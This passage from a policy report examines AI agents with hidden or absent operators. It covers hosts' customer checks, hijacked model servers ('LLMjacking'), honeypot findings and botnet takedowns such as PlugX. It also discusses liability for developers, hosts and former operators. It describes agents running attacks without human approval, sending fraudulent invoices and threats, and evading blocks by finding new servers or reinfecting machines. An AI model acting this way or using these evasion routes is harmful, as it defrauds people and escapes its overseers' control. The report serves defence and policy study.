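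The average understates the effect on cheap services. The department expected identification, verification and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes per customer. If staff time costs £30 an hour, each check would cost £10, which is two and a half months of revenue from a customer who pays £4 a month for a host's smallest server. Automation would reduce the cost, but hosts might still stop offering free trials.

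Small firms would find compliance hardest, and about 99% of the resellers in the high estimate had 500 or fewer employees. The department refused to exempt them because attackers would move to the exempt companies. This argument is convincing, since a criminal needs only one host that doesn't check. The department would, however, let an American reseller adopt its supplier's identification programme, and let a host with a good system for preventing abuse apply for an exemption. The i2Coalition wanted the industry to develop such systems before any rule took effect, and complained that the proposed standards for identity checks were too vague.

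Customers might also move to hosts in other countries. The Commerce Department's proposal did not cover American hosts' foreign subsidiaries, so a customer might have avoided the check by signing up with one. Tan fears that strict American rules could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. International standards would help with both problems. The Financial Action Task Force, founded in 1989, sets such standards for banks, but preventing financial crime is still expensive. Financial institutions worldwide spent an estimated $274.1 billion on it in 2022, according to Egan and Heim.

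The strength of the privacy objection depends on what a rule requires of hosts. A journalist in an authoritarian country may need to rent a server without giving a name, and criminals could steal a host's identity records. The Commerce Department's proposal would have reduced these risks a little by requiring hosts to keep only a description of the documents they checked and to limit access to staff who needed the records. A government could still demand the records, so the journalist would have to find a host in a country that doesn't require identity checks.

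Watching for misuse raises a more serious privacy problem. Egan and Heim reply that a host already knows how many hours of chip time each customer buys and doesn't need to look at anyone's code or data. That is enough to spot a training run, which uses thousands of chips, but not an agent. The invoice agent's server is about as busy as a small shop's website, so the host would have to read its customers' emails to find the threats. Tan notes that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, although they technically could.

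A duty to respond to complaints avoids most of this intrusion, but people could misuse it. A rival repair business might send false complaints about an honest agent, and a host that earns a few pounds a month from the account has little reason to investigate before switching the server off. The host could instead block the server's outgoing email, write to the customer and wait two days. An honest operator would have time to object. The web-design firm, whose details the agent had used to rent the second server, would learn that the server existed. If the agent was abandoned, nobody would reply, and the host could switch the server off.

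## Agents on hijacked machines, and stopping them without knowing who sent them

An agent can run on hijacked compute, meaning computers, model servers or accounts that somebody uses without the owner's permission, so it doesn't need its own rented server or vendor account. Even a host that checks every customer carefully may then have no useful name to give investigators, because the customer on record is a victim.

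Suppose the man behind the hidden invoice agent closes his vendor account and sends the agent's requests to a model server that a marine biology laboratory in Porto has left open to the internet. The laboratory rents the server in its own name. If police ask the host who the customer is, the host will correctly name the laboratory, which knows nothing about the agent.

### What people hijack

The security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when it mostly involved stolen access to paid accounts. In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026) recalls Sysdig's worst-case estimate that a victim could be charged $46,000 a day. As more organisations began to run open-weight models on their own machines, hijackers started using those as well.

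| What the hijacker uses | Customer on record | What the owner may notice | How the owner can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer | Whoever owns or rents it | A slow machine, unfamiliar traffic | Clean the machine or switch it off |
| A model server | The organisation that runs it | Busy chips | Require a password |
| A key to a vendor account | The paying customer | A large bill | Cancel the key |

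Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that besides saving money, hijackers gain anonymity and avoid the bans a vendor would impose for abuse.

The owner of a hijacked model server may hold very good evidence without knowing it. The security company Zenity points out that these servers keep no memory between requests, so an agent's software has to send its full instructions, list of tools and conversation every time. The laboratory in Porto could therefore read the same text that a vendor would see, including the threats to the dentist, but only if it were monitoring the server. Clark observes that servers strangers can find and use are usually unmonitored.

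### What decoy servers have recorded

Most measurements of hijacking come from honeypots, decoys that imitate carelessly configured servers and record whatever strangers send them. The security company Pillar ran one for 40 days in December 2025 and January 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions and an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days better than 40.

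The sessions came from several groups. One supplied silver.inc, a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40 to 60%. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate group looking for servers that connect models to files and databases.

Vectoral, a fraud detection company, put 14 decoys online in late October 2026. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. About three-quarters of the requests only checked which models a decoy had, which version it ran or whether it was working. One client sent the same arithmetic question 6,408 times.

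Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes a similar experiment by a single researcher, and Symantec ran its own decoy in 2026.

| Who ran the decoys | Period | Total recorded | Evidence of attempts to use a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pillar | 40 days | 35,000 sessions | No separate count |
| A single researcher | One month | More than 113,000 requests | 175 attempts to hijack the model in the last week |
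| Symantec | Until October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests | No separate count; most requests were scans, trials of stolen keys and searches for exposed files |
| Vectoral | Four weeks | 426,832 requests | About 6% of addresses asked for output |

The totals are not comparable because a session can contain many requests, and one busy program can send thousands. Vectoral's 6%, or somewhat fewer than 700 addresses, is probably the most informative figure because it separates visitors who tried to use a model from those who only looked.

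Clark cites researchers who found about 175,000 servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries, all running Ollama, a free program for hosting models. Strangers could have used any of these servers, but nobody knows how many were hijacked. Darktrace's *When AI Infrastructure Becomes Part of the Attack Surface* describes a real case, in which an intruder broke into a machine that connected an organisation to its AI models. The intruder seems to have wanted only the machine's processing power, to mine cryptocurrency.

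### People with tools, and agents acting alone

Scanning doesn't require AI, so most of this traffic is poor evidence about agents. Palisade Research's *Hunting for AI Hackers* describes decoys designed to distinguish AI agents from ordinary programs and people. The decoys contain hidden instructions that a language model is likely to follow and an ordinary program will ignore. They also time the replies, since a model usually answers more slowly than a simple script and faster than a person.

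Researchers can learn more when an agent sends its instructions to a decoy. In a study that ran from March to May 2026, Zenity recorded three operators whose agents did this, all on 19 and 20 March. The first operator told a hacking agent to work for at least 2,000 steps without asking permission and aimed it at a French auction site. The agent then received repeated orders to try again, which suggests that a person was watching. The second operator sent the agent a list of 150 tools but gave it no target. The third was using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, apparently to take websites' code apart. That operator's software disclosed the name of a GitHub account, the kind of slip that has exposed many human hackers, so Zenity has a likely lead to a person.

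Sysdig watched a more elaborate tool use a hijacked model server for about eight and a half hours on 12 June 2026. The model made the decisions at every stage of the attack. However, somebody kept adding stages and rewriting old ones during the session, and every target was a practice system on a private network. Clark concludes that a developer was still building the tool, but says its purpose is unclear.

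The agent that Symantec reported on 21 October 2026 comes closest to acting alone. Its instructions were to find new targets, steal passwords and install mining software for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Markovic (2026) explains in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that Symantec obtained these instructions because the operators sent their whole working prompt to a decoy, which they took for a real model. The decoy ran none of it, so the prompt is strong evidence of what the operators wanted but doesn't show that the agent could do it.

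*AI Agent Conducted a Cyberattack on Its Own* (Alger, 2026) reports an intrusion against a real victim in which an agent carried out the later stages in less than an hour.

In these reports, "autonomous" describes how long an agent works without approval, not whether it has an operator. Somebody appears to have launched every one of these agents for a purpose, so they belong to the hidden condition. But a hidden operator can be arrested or lose interest, and hijacked compute can keep the agent running longer after that. The abandoned invoice agent would run out of money in late January because it had to pay for its server and model. If it used hijacked machines for both, it could keep sending threats with no income until the machines' owners noticed.

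### Ending the activity without a name

Disruption means ending a harmful activity, whether or not anyone knows who is behind it. The dentist needs attribution to know whom to sue, but disruption can stop the invoices without it. Defenders against cybercrime have five main ways to disrupt it.

Defenders can redirect control traffic. Criminals often direct thousands of infected computers, known as a botnet, from a control server that the malware contacts for orders. If defenders take over the server's address or domain name, the infected computers contact the defenders' replacement server, called a sinkhole, instead. The sinkhole gives no orders and records the addresses of the computers that contact it, so that internet providers can warn the owners.

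Police can also seize the control server from its host, or ask a court to order a registry to hand over a domain name. Unlike a sinkhole, a seized server may contain evidence of who ran it.

Revoking credentials is usually faster because nobody has to go to court. A vendor can cancel a stolen key, or a company can change its passwords. Hugging Face replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, and it did so before it knew whose agents they were.

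A bank, payment company or cryptocurrency exchange can freeze funds. This can end a fraud by making it unprofitable, but the software keeps running, and a freeze won't deter an operator who isn't after money.

The most intrusive method is to remove the malware remotely. With a court's permission, police send infected computers a command that deletes it, usually without involving the owners.

For all five, defenders need to find something the activity depends on and someone with power over it. Sometimes that is much easier than finding the culprit, as two researchers discovered in 2023 when they bought control of a botnet for $7.

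### The PlugX worm

PlugX is spyware that hackers linked to the Chinese state have used for more than 15 years. In 2020 a group called Mustang Panda modified it to copy itself onto USB sticks and from them to other computers, so it could spread without its makers' help. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* traces one variant from Papua New Guinea in August 2022 to Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

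Copies of this worm received commands from a single internet address. When Aimé and Meslay, of the French security company Sekoia, checked the address on 21 September 2023, no machine was answering there (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). They acquired the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole, which was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. They had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record.

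Over six months the sinkhole received traffic from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. The number of addresses can differ from the number of infected computers. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses, so one infected laptop can appear dozens of times in six months. An office with 50 infected computers may appear as one address. The daily figure is the better guide to the botnet's size because addresses have less time to change.

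Mustang Panda no longer controlled these computers, but the worm was still spreading. A criminal could have taken over its command server for $7 before Sekoia did. SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* quotes Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over the server could send commands to every infected machine.

Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to clean the computers. The worm had a built-in command to delete itself, and a single reply from the sinkhole could trigger it on any infected machine. This left the worm on USB sticks, which could then infect the computer again. The other way was to send a small program that cleaned the stick as well, but it worked only if the stick was plugged in at the time, and it had to delete and move files on someone else's property. Sekoia offered to let each country's authorities choose between the two methods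 for their own networks.

French judicial authorities began removing the PlugX worm in July 2024, according to Vumetric's *French Authorities Launch Operation to Remove PlugX Malware from Infected Systems* (2024). Security Affairs reports that the Paris operation concerned a botnet used for espionage. Europol passed the removal method to other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in removal, and 10 carried it out under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor, mostly using the simpler self-delete command.

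The sinkhole sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses, almost 11 per address. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them, and some computers probably caught the worm again from a USB stick. The totals don't show which was more common.

In the United States, the FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, according to SOFX's *FBI Removes Chinese Backed PlugX Malware from Thousands of US Computers*. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the operation had removed the worm from more than 4,200 American computers. Even if the American and international totals don't overlap, they are small compared with the 90,000 or more addresses that had been contacting the sinkhole each day.

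### Conficker

Unlike PlugX, Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, had no single address to take over. Each copy calculated a list of 250 new domain names every day and checked them for orders, so the worm's authors needed to register only one. In early 2009 a group of security companies, researchers and domain registries began calculating the same lists in advance and registering or blocking the names.

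The worm's writers responded with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains. It also let infected computers pass updates directly to one another, and the writers used this route to deliver new software in April 2009. The containment largely held after that, and it never depended on knowing who had written the worm.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology found in 2015 that nearly a million machines still had Conficker, six years after the group took over its domain names and long after the attackers had abandoned it. National programmes to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. Many owners had no reason to act, since a worm that receives no commands causes little trouble they would notice.

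### Does an agent have a control point?

Malware of this kind follows a fixed program, so if its control server disappears, it can try only the alternatives that its authors built in. Those can still be good enough to cause trouble. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes malware that found its servers through four words in a poem, which its operators changed 11 times.

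An agent can also find a way around a block. If a mail company closes the invoice agent's account, the agent can read the error message, sign up somewhere else and carry on. Defenders who block one route at a time may therefore only slow it down.

The model is the exception, because an agent that has lost its model can't reason about how to find another. The remaining software is as limited as any worm. It may have a list of backup models or a program that scans for open servers, but if it has neither, the agent stops. The tool that Sysdig observed requested at least seven models, including three commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so its software could evidently work with several providers. According to Clark, the operator, not the tool, made the move to a free server.

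Defenders should try to cut off an agent's access to its model before its other resources, or cut off everything at once. An agent that loses its bank account on Monday but keeps its model until Friday has four days to find another way to collect money.

This is easiest when the agent uses a stolen key, because the vendor can cancel it. With open model servers, a lot depends on how quickly owners act. If an agent keeps finding new servers and uses every one until its owner locks it, then on average:

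servers in use = new servers found per day × days until the owner locks each one

If the agent finds two servers a day and owners take ten days to notice, it will have about 20 at any time, and losing one will make no difference. If owners lock their servers within six hours, the average falls to 0.5, and the agent will often have no model at all. Conficker's history suggests that owners would take longer than ten days. But a hijacked model server slows down or costs money, which gives its owner more reason to investigate than a dormant worm does.

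Defenders would lose this option if the agent ran its own model on a hijacked computer. The most capable open-weight models need expensive chips, and their owners are fairly likely to notice that the chips are in use. Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Four of the seven models that Sysdig's tool requested were open-weight, and three of those were small enough to run on a good home computer.

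Defenders could also use the model server as a sinkhole. Lenhard saw visitors try to replace the model on Vectoral's decoys, and warns that whoever controls a model's replies can change the actions of the software that relies on them. The laboratory in Porto could leave its server running and, with police approval, answer every request from the invoice agent with an instruction to stop. Unlike locking the server, this would not produce an error message that prompts the agent's software to look elsewhere. But it may not work, since the software could reject an unexpected reply. And if the agent is running on a second victim's computer, any reply that makes it delete files counts as remote removal.

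### Deleting code from a stranger's computer

In the United States, the authority for remote removal comes from Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which the FBI cited in the PlugX affidavit published by the Justice Department. Since December 2016, the rule has let one magistrate judge approve remote searches of computers outside the judge's district if a crime has damaged computers in five or more districts. Without it, the FBI might have needed a separate warrant in each district where it found an infected computer.

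The rule's text covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but doesn't mention deleting software. The FBI treats deletion as part of the seizure, and judges have accepted this several times. The Justice Department (2021) used the rule to uninstall intruders' code from Microsoft Exchange email servers, and its *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* concerns home and office routers in the KV botnet. This reading is convenient for the FBI, but no operator has contested it in court.

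The owners of the computers did not consent either. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reports that the FBI didn't warn them because the hackers might then have made adjustments. According to The Record's *DOJ deletes China-linked PlugX malware off more than 4,200 US computers*, the court let the government keep the operation secret from August until January, and owners were to hear about it afterwards through their internet providers.

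Secrecy makes sense against an active group, but it is harder to justify when the operator has gone, because nobody is left to tip off. An agent that reads its victim's email might still come across a warning sent there.

Supporters of removal can reply that asking for consent mostly fails. Owners had six years to remove Conficker, and many did nothing. An infected computer also endangers other people, because anyone who acquires the control address could use the computer to attack them. This argument is strong for PlugX, where the takeover cost $7, but weaker for malware that accepts orders only from someone with a secret key, because a stranger can't easily take that over.

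Both sides accept that a removal command could damage a bystander's machine, and the FBI tested for this. According to the affidavit quoted in Moonlock's *FBI remotely wiped Chinese malware from 4,000+ U.S. computers*, the self-delete command did not affect legitimate files or functions, or send the FBI any content from the computers. The test is fairly reassuring for PlugX because the same command worked on every infected machine.

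Remotely deleting an agent would be riskier than deleting the PlugX malware. Suppose a copy of the invoice agent is running on the server of a veterinary practice in Leicester, which uses OpenClaw for its own appointments. If the police deleted OpenClaw, they would disrupt those appointments. The agent may also have edited its own files, so a command that worked on one copy could fail on another or remove something that belongs to the vet. Investigators would have to inspect each machine first, which would mean reading more of the owner's data than the FBI said it collected from the PlugX victims.

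An agent removed from a hijacked machine may come back. The instructions Symantec captured included reinfecting systems the agent had already compromised. With PlugX, an infected USB stick could reinfect a cleaned machine by accident.

A warrant from one country also doesn't authorise police to change a computer in another. The PlugX server appeared to be in Tokyo (Nextgov's *FBI deleted Chinese malware from 4,200 US computers*, 2025), the authorities with access to it were French, and the infected computers were in more than 170 countries. The FBI asked for permission to clean only the computers in the United States. Sekoia's arrangement respected the same limit, which restricted the cleanup because 24 of the 34 countries that asked for data did not go on to removal. An agent that copied itself to a computer in one of those 24 countries would have been safe from removal there.

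### Who gives the order when there is no defendant?

A judge can issue a warrant even if the operator is unknown. The judge normally hears only from the police, and the warrant describes the place or computer to be searched but doesn't have to name a culprit. The FBI could therefore have cleaned the same computers even if it had never heard of Mustang Panda. In France, the Paris prosecutor supervised the operation as part of a criminal inquiry, which also doesn't require a named suspect. A private company has no equivalent power, however good its technical solution, and Sekoia waited for the authorities.

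In an ordinary case the police charge someone, and that person's lawyer can challenge the search. If the operator is dead or unknown, there will probably be no trial, so no defense lawyer will check whether the affidavit supporting the search was accurate. The owners of the cleaned computers could complain, but most will never know enough to do so.

A court could appoint an independent engineer to examine the command for removing the agent from hijacked machines, require the police to report how many machines the command damaged, and set aside money for repairs. It could also ask whether a milder measure would be enough. If the agent was designed to have no owner, the judge might want to hear from the person who launched it, who can't stop it but may know what deleting it would destroy.

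Police rarely need to go that far for something like the invoice agent. They could ask the laboratory in Porto to put a password on its model server, the mail company to close the account that sends the threats, and the bank to freeze the money. The laboratory doesn't need a warrant to lock its own server, so it could do this the same afternoon it is asked. The agent's software might find another open server by the evening, and the police would then have to contact that server's owner too.

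## Holding developers, hosts and former operators liable

A bank can freeze the invoice agent's account and a mail company can close its mailbox, but neither step repays people who have already lost money. To be repaid, a victim must find someone who is liable, meaning someone the law requires to compensate for the harm. If the operator is unknown, dead or penniless, the victim must seek compensation from the companies that trained, supplied or hosted the agent, or from whoever ran it last.

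### Fault-based and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, usually called negligence, the victim has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. For example, someone who keeps a tiger pays for the injuries it causes, even if the cage was well built. Product liability is partly strict, because the victim has to show that the product was defective but not that the manufacturer was careless.

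Compensation also differs from punishment. It repairs the victim's loss, and an insurer or employer can pay it for somebody else, whereas punishment usually requires a guilty state of mind. The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* points out that computer-misuse laws are written for a human intruder acting with intent, so they fit badly when an agent breaks in without instructions. This is a bigger problem for prosecutors than for victims, because a court can order compensation without finding anyone guilty of a crime.

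Lawyers disagree about how far strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, should extend to AI. The preamble to the EU's product liability rules, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, describes it as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo expects that courts that see AI as socially useful will reject strict liability for AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the industry has few settled standards for any of these.

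Another law professor, Anat Lior, told Axios that victims can sometimes prove fault without knowing how an AI system works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A bill for repairs nobody ordered is similarly good evidence that something went wrong. But the car has one obvious manufacturer, while several companies and a dead web designer contributed to the invoice agent.

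### The EU's product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products put on the market or into use after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still covers earlier products.

A court can help victims get evidence by ordering the manufacturer to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. The manufacturer can't escape liability through a contract. The three-year period for suing starts only once victims know, or should know, whom to sue, which helps when attribution is slow.

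The directive also deals with untraceable manufacturers. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative is liable too. If the victim can't identify any of these parties within the EU, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. This works for a toaster because the shop that sold it knows where it came from, but nobody sold the invoice agent to the people it emails, so they have no distributor to ask.

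The bigger obstacle is that the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property, or lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used professionally. Financial losses count only if they result from harm the directive covers, so someone who pays a false invoice and loses only money apparently can't claim. If the threats caused a medically recognised psychological illness, that person could claim for the illness and any resulting loss of earnings.

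A second law might have helped with financial losses. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation in fault-based claims under national law. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, objected that victims of general-purpose AI would struggle to prove fault and argued for strict liability instead. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, amid renewed calls for legislation.

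### American proposals

The United States has no federal law that makes AI developers liable for what agents do, so victims depend mainly on ordinary state law. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, for example, a court allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developer to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

The most relevant federal proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its three sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

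The rule's scope depends on what "unintended" means. If it means unintended by the person who ran the agent, the rule would cover the abandoned invoice agent, because the web designer wanted honest repairs. It would not cover the version with the hidden operator, who wrote the threats himself.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Several senators from both parties want AI makers and users to face criminal as well as civil liability (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

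An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)). Under it, the company that deployed a system could ask a court to dismiss the case against it if the developer is available and solvent, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. That provision addresses cases in which the deployer is in court and the developer may be missing, which is the opposite of the problem of a missing operator.

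Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a broader bill that would cover financial and reputational harm. Someone who paid a false invoice could claim under it. Scott Shambaugh, whom the MJ Rathbun agent attacked in a blog post, might also be able to claim.

Other proposals apply only to disasters. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harms, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would do roughly the reverse. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it publishes a safety protocol and a transparency report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025)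 calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" that encourages companies to be open about their practices. But if an agent with no identifiable operator caused a disaster, the immunity could remove the only defendant able to pay.

### Developers and old open-weight models

A plaintiff can argue that the developer released a defective model or was careless in releasing it. This argument is strongest if the developer also sells access to the model and can change it while customers' agents are running. The abandoned invoice agent began to send false invoices after its vendor replaced the model. If other legitimate agents started billing strangers in the same week, a court would find it hard to blame the invoice agent's dead designer.

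Causation is the weakest point in the case against the developer, who can reasonably argue that the defect was in the agent, not the model. The same model may serve thousands of businesses without inventing a debt, and the agent's instructions, tools and falling income all influenced what it did.

The case becomes weaker still if the developer released the model for download years ago. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model in January 2027, and in 2032 an abandoned agent that runs it deletes a French family's photographs. The directive covers lost personal data, but the family would face four difficulties:

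1. **The open-source exemption.** The directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A student's hobby project is exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract paying customers probably isn't, because a commercial supply can be free of charge.
2. **Later changes.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it or uses it commercially counts as its manufacturer. The original developer can argue that the modification caused the defect.
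3. **What the developer could have known.** A developer is not liable if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. In 2027, nobody could test the model with tools that someone invented in 2031.
4. **Time.** The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market, so the family would have to sue by January 2037.

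The second difficulty may make it easier for a developer that foresees very little to blame other people's modifications. Unless product safety rules provide otherwise, a change is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee it in the original risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill on product liability has a better test. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably", so a developer gains nothing by failing to anticipate something obvious, such as further training.

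The third difficulty depends partly on whether the developer still controls the model. Under the directive, a manufacturer controls a product for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, and it can be liable for failing to supply a safety update. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Courts will have to decide whether being able to publish a correction amounts to control.

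Models already in circulation, such as Kimi K2.5, came out too early to fall under the new directive. The AI LEAD Act would cover them because it would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harmful conduct happened earlier. Mondaq warns that this may be unfair to defendants. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer would also have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, or stop deploying its systems there. This would help an American victim sue Moonshot AI. Liability for an old model can influence what a developer releases next, but it would not affect the copies of Kimi that people have already downloaded.

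### Vendors, hosts and owners of unsecured machines

A model vendor could be liable for carelessly serving a harmful agent. Under the EU directive, it might also count as the maker of a defective component, because components include digital services that a product needs to work, and an agent can't work without a model. The claim against the vendor is strongest if it leaves an account open after police have matched a canary to that account and told the vendor. Before any warning, the vendor has little reason to suspect the account, so the claim is weakest then.

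The theory against a host is similar, but the host knows less. Apart from any regulatory duty to check its customers, a host mainly risks liability if it ignores a detailed complaint. Even then, the victim would struggle to recover losses from before the complaint, because a prompt response would not have prevented them. Lior argues that frontier labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

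The owner of an unsecured machine is the least promising defendant. A victim could argue that the marine biology laboratory in Porto was negligent to leave its model server open to strangers, but courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. When a driver has left the keys in a car and a thief has stolen it and caused an accident, many American courts have refused to hold the driver liable, though some have allowed such claims. The laboratory could also argue that its carelessness made no difference, because the agent could have used many other open servers. The victim's case would be strongest if the laboratory knew about the invoices and still left the server open.

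### Does walking away end responsibility?

The last known operator chose to launch the agent and decided what it should do. However, the principle that often makes employers pay for harm their employees cause at work is a poor fit for an abandoned agent. Kolt quotes the standard American definition of an agency relationship, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. After an operator dies or loses the keys, nobody controls the agent.

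Victims would do better to focus on what the operator did before leaving. They have a strong case against the programmer who put the invoice agent on sealed machines, because he knew nobody would be able to stop it and deliberately made this permanent. The web designer is harder to blame because her agent lost its operator when she died in March, not through carelessness. A court might still decide that she should have set the agent to stop if she didn't renew it.

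Giving up ownership doesn't cancel liability for an earlier mistake. Fagan, who concentrates on ownership, imagines an automated newsletter that finds articles, sends them to subscribers and collects payment. If the record of who owns it disappears, the newsletter keeps running as before. If software runs on a server that only one person uses, Fagan would generally give ownership to that person. If it runs on a large cloud service, he would let the first person to gain decrypted access take it over. If nobody wanted it, the government or a charity could offer a bounty.

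This rule could work for the newsletter, which makes money and harms no one. It has several problems when applied to the invoice agent. A stranger can't tell whether the agent is abandoned or has a hidden operator, so the rule could reward people for breaking into other people's software. An honest person who took the agent over would have to end the fraud that funds it, and might face claims from its victims. The bounty would have to be large enough to cover the lost income and any claims. If the agent runs inside a sealed chip, no one may be able to gain access.

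A person can remain liable for an animal after it escapes. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is strictly liable for the damage it does. A keeper who loses or abandons the animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it on. American law has traditionally been more lenient about native species. Someone whose captive fox escapes and returns to the wild generally stops being strictly liable for it, but someone whose tiger escapes remains strictly liable.

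The English rule is attractive for agents because people couldn't escape responsibility by abandoning them. Under a similar rule, the web designer's estate would remain responsible until somebody else took over. But tigers are known to be dangerous, whereas the invoice agent was harmless for months, and its vendor replaced its underlying model in June. Unlike a tiger, an agent may also be able to copy itself, and it has no natural lifespan.

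The law on shipwrecks deals better with owners who can't or won't pay. The Nairobi Convention, in force since 2015, makes a ship's registered owner liable for removing a dangerous wreck. Owners of ships of 300 gross tonnage or more must carry insurance for this, and a government can claim directly from the insurer. The system works because ships are registered and port officials can ask for the insurance certificate. Agents have no compulsory register and, unlike wrecks, can move. Hosts and payment companies could check for insurance as port officials do and refuse uninsured agents, but only if they can recognise an agent.

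### Bonds posted in advance

An oil well can leak for decades after its operator goes bankrupt. American regulators therefore require operators to post a bond, which the government can use to plug the wells if the operator leaves without doing so. The operator gets the money back after plugging them.

These bonds have often been far too small. American government auditors found that federal bonds averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, while even a low-cost cleanup came to about $20,000, leaving taxpayers at risk of paying the difference. Canada gives cleanup more protection in bankruptcy, because its Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a bankrupt oil company's assets must go towards its environmental duties before its lenders receive anything. A similar rule for agents could require an estate to pay for shutting down an agent before paying other creditors or heirs.

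A bond would suit an abandoned agent better than insurance, which lapses when the operator stops paying premiums. Hosts could collect a deposit when a customer first runs an agent that takes payments. But the host wouldn't know when to return the deposit, because it is very difficult to prove that every copy of an agent has stopped, whereas an inspector can check that a well is plugged. The amount would also be hard to set. A regulator can estimate the cost of plugging a well from its depth and location, but an agent that costs £6 a day to run could do £100 or £1 million of damage. And the man with the false name wouldn't tell the host that he was running an agent.

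### A claim for €20,000

Suppose the abandoned invoice agent sends false bills to the owner of a bakery in Lyon, whose accounting software pays them automatically. By the time she notices, she has paid 40 invoices of €500 each, a total of €20,000. How much she recovers depends on the system of liability and on these assumptions:

- She runs the bakery as a sole trader and claims under French law, which allows fault-based claims for purely financial loss.
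- The agent's victims have lost €80,000 altogether, so her share of any limited pot is a quarter.
- The web designer's estate has €6,000 left. A court decides that she was careless to make no arrangements for the agent after her death.
- The dentist in Leeds complained to the host after the baker's thirtieth payment. The host carelessly ignored the complaint, and the other ten payments followed.
- The host holds a €5,000 bond that the designer posted.
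- A compensation fund covers each victim's losses up to €10,000.

Each row of the table treats one system separately. None includes legal costs or money still in the agent's own account.

| System | Calculation | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Estate: €6,000 ÷ 4 = €1,500; host: 10 × €500 = €5,000 | €6,500 |
| Strict developer liability under the EU directive | Purely financial loss is not covered | €0 |
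| Strict developer liability that includes financial loss | The developer pays in full | €20,000 |
| Bond | €5,000 ÷ 4 | €1,250 |
| Compensation fund | Loss up to the limit | €10,000 |

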